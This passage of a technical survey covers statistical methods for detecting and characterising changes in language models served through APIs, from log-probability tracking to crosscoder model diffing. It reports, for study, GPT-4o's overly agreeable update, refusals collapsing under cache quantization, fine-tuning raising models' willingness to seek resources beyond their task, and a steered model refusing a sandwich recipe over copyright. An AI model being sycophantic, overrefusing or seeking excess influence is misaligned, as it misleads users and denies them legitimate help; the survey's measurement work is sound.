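| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They cover one reply to each prompt per hour, so collecting the ten replies per prompt used in the tests would take ten hours.

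Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be removed. Every method had trouble detecting adapters, apparently because they change the weights so little. One step of adapter training changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning did.

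The main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. They could reach 710, and 164 of these (23%) returned log-probabilities. A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

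### Prompts on which two tokens tie

For the other 77% of endpoints, an examiner has only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get far more information from each reply by choosing prompts for which the two most probable first tokens of the reply are almost exactly tied. They call these prompts border inputs.

A model gives each token a score zᵢ and samples it with probability

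pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σexp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens matter, and a small change to the model raises the score of one of them by 0.01. The table shows how that token's probability changes if the scores were tied before, and if the token was already ahead by 1.

| Temperature | Tied before the change | Ahead by 1 before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.502 | 0.731 → 0.733 |
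| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

If the top tokens are tied, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and at a low enough temperature the model then gives the same token every time. If one token was already clearly ahead, the same change has no visible effect.

The theory behind the method generalises this. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens, its square is

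p(1 − p)d² / T²,

where p is the probability of one token and d measures how strongly the change affects the gap between the scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Otherwise p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same sharp division for any number of tokens, except for rare changes that leave the tied scores equal.

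Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding creates some, and variation between batches makes other close pairs behave like ties. The examiner can find border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. Two other endpoints, on Amazon Bedrock, hid the model's reasoning, which also hid the first token of output.

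The examiner then sends each of five border inputs 50 times and records how often each token appears in the replies. At each later check, the examiner sends each input three times. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares, measures how far the new replies differ from the record. If two tokens each appeared half the time before and one now appears in all three replies, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would also give three identical replies a quarter of the time, so a single input would often mislead. If the inputs behave independently, all five would do this by chance only once in 1,024 checks.

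On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. The best competing method that used only text, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Log-probability tracking was still slightly more accurate.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B. Customers who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old name. After such a change, the examiner may need new border inputs because the old ones depended on the old model's ties, but set-up at these endpoints cost less than half a cent.

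### False alarms in continuous monitoring

Frequent testing produces many false alarms. An examiner who tests an endpoint every hour and reports every p-value below 0.01 can expect 88 false alarms a year. With 189 endpoints, the total would be more than 16,000. To expect only one a year across all 189, the examiner would need a threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and a permutation test would need well over a million shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

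The usual calculation may also understate the problem because it assumes that calls vary independently. Calls in the same busy minute may run in batches of similar size and have similar errors. Fifty calls made in quick succession could differ from fifty made overnight even though the model is the same.

Chauvin and colleagues faced this problem when they tracked the log-probabilities of 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 hourly readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes were in open-weight models.

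This rule avoids most false alarms but makes the test considerably less sensitive. An S of 1.0 means that the average token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.02 in the earlier example would be 50 times too small to report, and the rule would probably also miss many of the subtle changes in TinyChange. The 37 cases are therefore best read as a count of large changes.

Hourly calls would also have done little to expose Anthropic's routing error in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a monitor making 24 calls a day would have reached one of those servers about once every five days, and the daily average would hardly have changed.

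A monitor can also accumulate evidence over repeated tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that samples replies to fixed prompts every few hours and compares them with a baseline. It converts the resulting p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 if nothing has changed. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 0.64 becomes 0.625. If each e-value averages at most 1 regardless of the earlier results, the chance that their running product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. With an alarm threshold of 100, a single p-value of 0.01 would not trigger an alarm, but three in a row would, because their e-values multiply to 125.

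That guarantee may not hold here, because every new sample is compared with the same baseline. If the baseline is unusual, all the later p-values will be too low. Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine their e-values, so it is unclear whether their method accounts for this.

In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each check uses 800 short requests, far more than methods that rely on log-probabilities or border inputs need.

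### What caused the change

An alarm shows that replies have changed but gives little indication of why. When Stability Monitor detected a change at Parasail, a hosting company, in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, a customer could equally have suspected quantization. Providers may not be willing to explain a change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked several about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

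Some endpoints may have no stable baseline for comparison. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes. DeepInfra might have been changing its system constantly or splitting requests among several different set-ups, and either would produce much the same pattern of repeated alarms.

A large statistical change can also be trivial. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the names of the most likely tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that a superficial change to the tokenizer caused this. Conversely, a provider could shorten long answers at busy times without affecting the first token, so a test that checks only that token would miss the change.

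### Whether an earlier evaluation still applies

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become excessively agreeable. The company reversed the update within four days. The model kept its name, so researchers who had evaluated it shortly before the update could not tell whether their findings still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (May 2026) to separate two parts of any safety claim. The first is that a system had a certain property when somebody tested it. The second is that people who later use the same name reach the same system. If the second part is uncertain, a group that fails to reproduce a result cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong, its own method differed or the system had changed.

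A dated version name is supposed to refer to a model that doesn't change. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this using a code that OpenAI returned with each reply to identify the configuration of its servers. Between March and May 2026, they sent 69,600 requests to six model names, with the same prompt, settings and account each time. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for the alias gpt-4.1. For gpt-4o-2024-08-06 there were 129, and the most common code appeared in only 10.2% of replies.

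They conclude that even a dated name does not identify a fixed configuration. The model did not necessarily behave in 129 different ways, since many of the differences could be in hardware or software with almost no effect on replies. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers and now lists it as deprecated. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 19 OpenAI endpoints, including this version of GPT-4o, and found no changes. Their monitoring covered different months and could detect only large shifts, but the result is a reason not to discard an evaluation just because the code is new.

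A more useful precaution is to record a behavioural fingerprint during the evaluation, consisting of a set of queries and the model's responses. Anyone who later relies on the result can repeat the queries and check whether the endpoint still responds in the same way. A match supports the earlier result but doesn't prove that the system is identical, because a change may affect only questions outside the fingerprint. A dishonest provider could also recognise the queries and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some of the queries, keeping others secret, and replacing queries regularly.

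Proof that holds against a dishonest provider would have to come from inside its servers. Ristea and Mavroudis propose running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign each reply together with a record of the exact weights and settings used. Changing the weights or settings would change the record. The provider would have to cooperate and set the system up honestly, and the key-management infrastructure needed to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI.

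## Comparing two versions by their test results

Customers who know that a model has changed usually want to find out whether it has got better or worse. Giving both versions the same test and comparing the scores can easily mislead them, as a widely read study of ChatGPT shows.

### The ChatGPT drift study

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and submitted the unedited replies to an automatic checker, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the paper seemed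 to confirm it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The step-by-step reasoning mostly didn't check whether the numbers were prime. In one reply, the March version listed the possible factors of 19,997 and stated that none of them divided it, without doing any division.

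The programming result also reflected a change in behavior. The June version put formatting marks before and after its code, and the checker could not run replies containing them. Chen and colleagues had not originally checked whether the code was correct. For a revised version of the paper, they removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers to the prime test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If its results on the primes were the same as before, the March version got about 70% of the composites right, so it was not just guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor may have used harder composites, because they left out numbers with factors below 30. The June version must have got nearly every composite right and nearly every prime wrong, which looks like a fixed answer of "not prime".

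Another of Chen and colleagues' tests suggests that the change was in how much GPT-4 benefited from an instruction to reason step by step. They asked it to count "happy numbers", which are defined by a simple rule about digits, with and without that instruction. In March, the instruction raised accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. The June version did no worse without the instruction, at 32.0%, but adding it raised accuracy only to 35.2%.

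This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability, what a model can do with a suitable prompt, and behaviour, what it does with a particular one. They argue that capabilities come from pretraining, which companies don't repeat for each update, so updates should mainly change behaviour. The argument is weaker for a model like Composer 2, which got about three-quarters of its compute after its base model was finished. A customer whose software depended on the old behaviour had a problem whether the model's capabilities had changed or only its behaviour.

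A test therefore needs questions covering each possible correct answer, and the examiner should report the results for each answer separately. The examiner should also count format mistakes separately from mistakes of substance. One prompt is not enough to measure ability, because the new version may need a different one.

### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose that the old version of a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 820. If the two scores, a = 0.80 and b = 0.82, came from separate sets of n = 1,000 questions, the test statistic would be

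z = (b − a) / √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n) = 0.02/0.0175 ≈ 1.1.

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The usual threshold is a z of 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

But both versions answered the same questions, so, as with the agreement-rate tester, this formula probably overstates the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison instead. If d is the new version's score on a question minus the old version's, the standard error of the average difference is

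SE = √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) = Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(old, new).

If the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, the covariance is positive, which makes the standard error smaller. To calculate the covariance, the examiner needs each version's result on every question. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
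| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 |

The paired z introduced earlier uses only the 120 questions on which the results differ. With 70 gains and 50 losses,

z = (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50) ≈ 1.8.

Pairing has reduced the standard error from 1.75 percentage points to 1.1, but z is still short of 1.96.

This is McNemar's test, published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact form of it. If neither version is better, each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. In 120 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 happens about 8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.08.

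A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is 3.1 points in this example. It would need about 2,350 questions to have the same chance of detecting a two-point difference.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers per problem.

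These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a test has several questions about each passage, a model that misreads one passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

### Answer flips

In the example, the score rose by two points, but 12% of the results changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues called these changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared compressed models with the originals on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy usually differed by no more than two points, while up to 13.6% of the results flipped.

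Gains and losses tend to balance because models are usually less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If it had started with 600 correct answers out of 1,000, it would have lost 30 of them and changed about 53 wrong answers. Since one of the three other options is correct, about 18 of those 53 would become correct by chance, and Dutta and colleagues found that the real share is typically higher. The score would fall by about one percentage point at most, although nearly 5% of the answers would have switched between correct and wrong.

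People who rely on a model may care most about the losses, or negative flips. In the example, the new version loses 50 of the 800 questions that the old version got right, a rate of 6.25%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. As the title indicates, none worked universally, so the examiner has to run both versions.

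Many flips do not mean that a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions in several set-ups and compared each with the original run. Their p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a decline.

| What changed | Change in score (points) | Results flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (second run) | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Type of processor | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
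| 8-bit floating-point model | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The two 8-bit set-ups had almost the same number of flips, but only one had a significant loss of accuracy. Rounding differences on the server caused some flips even when the model had not changed. The flip rate therefore helps measure how different two versions are, while the balance of gains and losses shows which is better.

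Reports on compressed models often give an average KL divergence instead, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) used 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models to test how well such measures predict changes in the most probable token. Total variation distance predicted these changes best. Its median ratio to the share of changed tokens was close to one, so an average distance of 0.04 typically means the top token changes at about 4% of positions. For KL divergence, the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts. Neither measure shows how many final answers change, since a model can reach the same answer in different words.

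### Safety before and after a change

A steady refusal rate can also hide flips. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the cache in which a model stores intermediate values for the text it has already processed. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B refused 33.4% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test, compared with 35.6% before compression. It complied with 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused. These figures imply that, out of 320 requests, the model stopped refusing 23 and started refusing 16. The paired z is only 1.1, so this test does not show that the model refuses less overall, although it switched between refusing and complying on 39 requests.

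Some other models changed much more. On another set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of its refusals even with a 3-bit cache.

Ordinary quality scores may not show that a model's refusal rate has dropped. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of models and storage formats. In nine of them, quality improved or fell by less than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. A second grader relabelled 11,470 replies, but none of the nine verdicts changed. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be affected less.

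Safety tests can also give conflicting results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics was less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

The result can even depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure how often the model declined to seek more resources or influence than its task required. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, compared with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice.

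| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% version would have passed as unchanged. An operator who later switched off reasoning to save money would have got a very different model. Kaplan therefore recommends testing safety in both settings.

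The version trained on correct advice is a useful control because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. With reasoning on, the original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct advice 79%, and the version trained only on harmful advice 62%. The 8-point drop between the original and the version trained on correct advice may be due to chance, because this part of the test had 35 requests and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

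### What to hold fixed

A difference in scores reflects everything that differed between the two runs. To attribute it to the model, the examiner should use the same prompts, system message, tools, sampling settings, length limit and grader for both versions.

Using the same prompts can still favour one version. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version did not always reply in the format the program required. If a customer wants to know whether an update will work in an existing product, the product's own prompts are the right ones to use. To compare the versions' capabilities, the examiner should put equal effort into finding good prompts for each.

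Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Suppose an update reduces the probability of a correct answer to a yes-or-no question from 60% to 55%. At temperature 0, both versions always answer correctly, so the score stays the same. If the probability instead falls from 51% to 49%, the score on that question drops from 100% to 0%. Keeping the customer's usual temperature and averaging several answers avoids both problems.

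The limit on reply length matters most for reasoning models. If the new version reasons for longer, it will run out of tokens more often, and a test that counts unfinished replies as wrong will make it look less able. Kaplan allowed 8,000 tokens per reply, repeated the question up to three times if the model had not answered, and reported unanswered questions separately.

The examiner should also run the old version twice, to see how much its answers vary between runs. In a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the questions in June than in March. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's, so randomness could not explain the shift. It is best to run both versions on the same server at about the same time. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to 3 points between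 servers.

Many tests use another language model as the grader, and that model can change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the grader of a fixed set of proposals. The new grader gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Changing the grading instructions can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated such a change by telling the grader to choose the lower of two adjacent scores whenever it was unsure.

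The remedy is to keep the old version's replies and have one grader score both sets. Regrading some stored replies from time to time also shows whether the grader has changed. A fixed grader does not have to be perfect because, as Kaplan argues, any bias that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison. But the bias may not be equal. If the grader favours long answers and the new version writes longer ones, the new version's score will rise even if its answers are no better.

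### Many tests at once

Comparing two versions on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a significance threshold of 0.05, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which the agreement-rate tester also uses, reduces this chance to at most 5%.

Kübler and colleagues suggest combining the benchmarks if the only question is whether the new version has become worse on any of them. Adding up the gains and losses works best when a decline affects many benchmarks. When it affects only one, it is better to take the benchmark with the most significant decline and compare it with the worst result in simulations where nothing has changed. Fisher's method is a compromise between these two approaches.

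A combined score can hide a serious change in one area. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of safety behaviour, Kaplan found no change in the overall score but clear declines in two of them. Selecting the largest changes tends to overstate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions to retest those two areas. In the area shown in the table above, the decline with reasoning on and only harmful training answers shrank from about 18 points to 12 on the new questions.

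The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of versions. Six models, for example, form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a sound ranking requires both pairing the models' results on each test item and correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Showing that two versions are equivalent

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. To show that two versions perform equally well, the examiner has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. This requires choosing a margin before the test, such as 3 points in either direction. One test then checks whether the new version could be worse by 3 points or more, and another whether it could be better by 3 points or more. If both reject at the 5% level, the versions are equivalent within the margin. This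 is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval,

difference ± 1.645 × SE,

lies entirely between −3 and +3.

In the example with 70 gains and 50 losses, the difference is 2.0 points and the standard error is 1.1, so the interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8. This does not show that the versions are equivalent within 3 points, but the difference is not significant in the usual two-sided test either, so the examiner needs more questions. The result does rule out a decline of 3 points, which may be all a customer needs to know before accepting an update.

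If there had been 61 gains and 59 losses instead, the interval would run from −1.6 to 2.0, and the versions would count as equivalent even though 12% of the results had flipped. An equivalence test on scores shows that two versions do equally well on average, but people may still notice if one replaces the other.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used this method to test compressed copies of Qwen2.5-7B. A grader rated replies to 220 prompts from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set the margin in advance at 0.3 points. A 4-bit copy was equivalent to the original, but a 3-bit copy was not. It lost 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so equivalence on one kind of task does not guarantee equivalence on another.

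This result is compatible with Kübler and colleagues' finding that 4-bit copies were significantly worse. They tested different models with a different compression method, but the two findings could both hold even for a single model. Their 4-bit Llama lost 1.73 points, with a standard error of 0.22, so the 90% interval for the loss runs from about 1.4 to 2.1. That whole interval lies above zero and below 3, so the loss is statistically significant but still within a 3-point margin. Whether it matters depends on whether 3 points was a sensible margin for the intended use, so the examiner has to choose and justify the margin before seeing the result.

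## Finding out what changed between two versions

An equivalence test covers only the abilities it measures, so an update can pass it and still change something nobody thought to test. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers asked two versions of Claude to review the same 24 papers and to accept roughly the top 30%. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, a difference that few general benchmarks would have revealed.

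Model diffing tries to find such differences without a list of what to look for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people can only write tests for risks they have already thought of. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing might have caught GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness before the April 2025 update reached the public, though nobody has tried this.

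### Proposing differences and checking them

The simplest approach needs only the two versions' replies. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, divide the work between several language models:

1. The examiner sorts a large collection of prompts into groups by topic and sends every prompt to both versions.
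2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes one hypothesis about how the versions differ.
3. Another language model reads the hypothesis and a reply to a fresh prompt, without knowing which version wrote the reply. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for which version the reply fits better.
4. After many such replies, a statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two versions better than chance would.
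5. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decides which hypotheses pass. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5%.

With m hypotheses, the last step sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m. The first k hypotheses pass. For p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three hypotheses pass. The Holm–Bonferroni correction would accept only the first, because it limits the chance of even one false discovery.

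To measure the hit rate, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts on 35 other topics. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, and 65% named the hidden persona. Most of the others described related but vaguer traits. In all 144 runs, at least one hypothesis named the persona. This was a fairly easy test, because a persona is likely to affect almost every reply.

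They then compared three models with altered versions of them. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Personality statements (of 135) | Sentences to complete (of 50) | Common misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with ten facts edited | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 7B made to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

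Editing ten facts in the model had unexpected side effects. One of the facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It even described entertainers as political figures. A conventional personality test with yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

The zero in the last row is encouraging, because a method prone to false discoveries would probably have reported something. But the two Llama 2 models do differ when completing sentences, where the altered one more often left blanks or got facts wrong. A finding of no difference therefore applies only to the kind of prompt the examiner used.

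A hypothesis can also pass without being true in every detail. If the hypothesis is that the new version is more cautious, more formal and less accurate, a large difference in formality alone could be enough for it to pass. Pope and colleagues therefore treat the hypotheses as evidence of a difference, not as an exact account of it. At about 9 cents per hypothesis, an examiner can afford to follow up the important ones with separate tests.

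### One dictionary for two models

An examiner with access to the weights can compare the two versions' activations, as methods such as REEF do to test for descent. Individual units rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse dictionary to express each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as a request for harmful instructions.

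A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse dictionary for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

1. The researchers run both versions on the same texts and record the activations of the same layer.
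2. An encoder converts each pair of activation lists into a single set of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Both versions share these strengths.
3. Each feature j has two decoder vectors, bⱼ for the base version and cⱼ for the chat version. Multiplying them by the feature's strength fⱼ and adding up the results gives approximations of the two original lists, Σfⱼbⱼ and Σfⱼcⱼ (plus a constant for each version).
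4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder vectors to make these approximations as accurate as possible with few active features.
5. The researchers then sort the features by the lengths of their decoder vectors, using

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖)).

If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the base version, its vector b should shrink to zero, which gives a Δ of 1. Minder and colleagues call features with a Δ above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

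They found that this sorting can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty, proportional to f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖), to keep the number of active features low. This penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

One is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature of strength 1 really contributes a vector of length 2.0 to the chat version and 0.5 to the base version. If training minimises the squared error plus 1.2 times each vector's length, the best length is the true length minus 0.6, or zero if that is negative. The two lengths become 1.4 and 0, so Δ is 1 and the feature is classed as chat-only. The true lengths would have given a Δ of 0.875, which is below the chat-only threshold.

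The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses separate features for the same concept in the two versions. A shared feature with strength 1 and a decoder length of 2 in each version has a penalty of 4. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 1 and length 2, also have a total penalty of 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

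To detect these errors, they fit each chat-only feature to the base version's activations, choosing the multiple β that minimises

Σ‖βf(x)c − h(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the base version's activation list for text x. They then divide β by the corresponding value for the chat version. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat version, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled chat-only failed a version of this check.

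The remedy is to limit the number of active features with a different method, called BatchTopK. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, up to a fixed average number per text, and sets the rest to zero. This method doesn't push the decoder vectors towards zero length. It also discourages splitting one concept into two features, because both would count towards the limit. With this change, most of the features labelled chat-only passed the check. They included features for questions about the model's own emotions, for false statements by the user, and for several reasons to refuse a request.

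Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added groups of chat features to the base version's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat version, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat version's. For nine tokens near the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, sorting by Δ did not identify the more influential half.

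Using every feature closed 78% of the gap for those early tokens but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. An accurate list of features can therefore still leave out much of what changed.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare models of different designs, because each model has its own decoder vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to do this. They divide the features into one set for each model and a shared set before training, rather than sorting them afterward. A feature in one model's set cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false positives.

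They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. To check what a feature does, they used *steering*, which means adding the feature's vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding one of its features produced propaganda in line with the Chinese Communist Party, and subtracting the feature produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, steering with the feature strongly affected Qwen's agreement with the party's narratives but had almost no effect on Llama's. A feature in Llama had a similar effect on claims of American superiority.

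Earlier work had led the researchers to expect such political features, but not the feature they found in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model tried to write out copyrighted texts but mostly made them up.

Unlike these examples, most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidate differences that other tests can confirm or reject.

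### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

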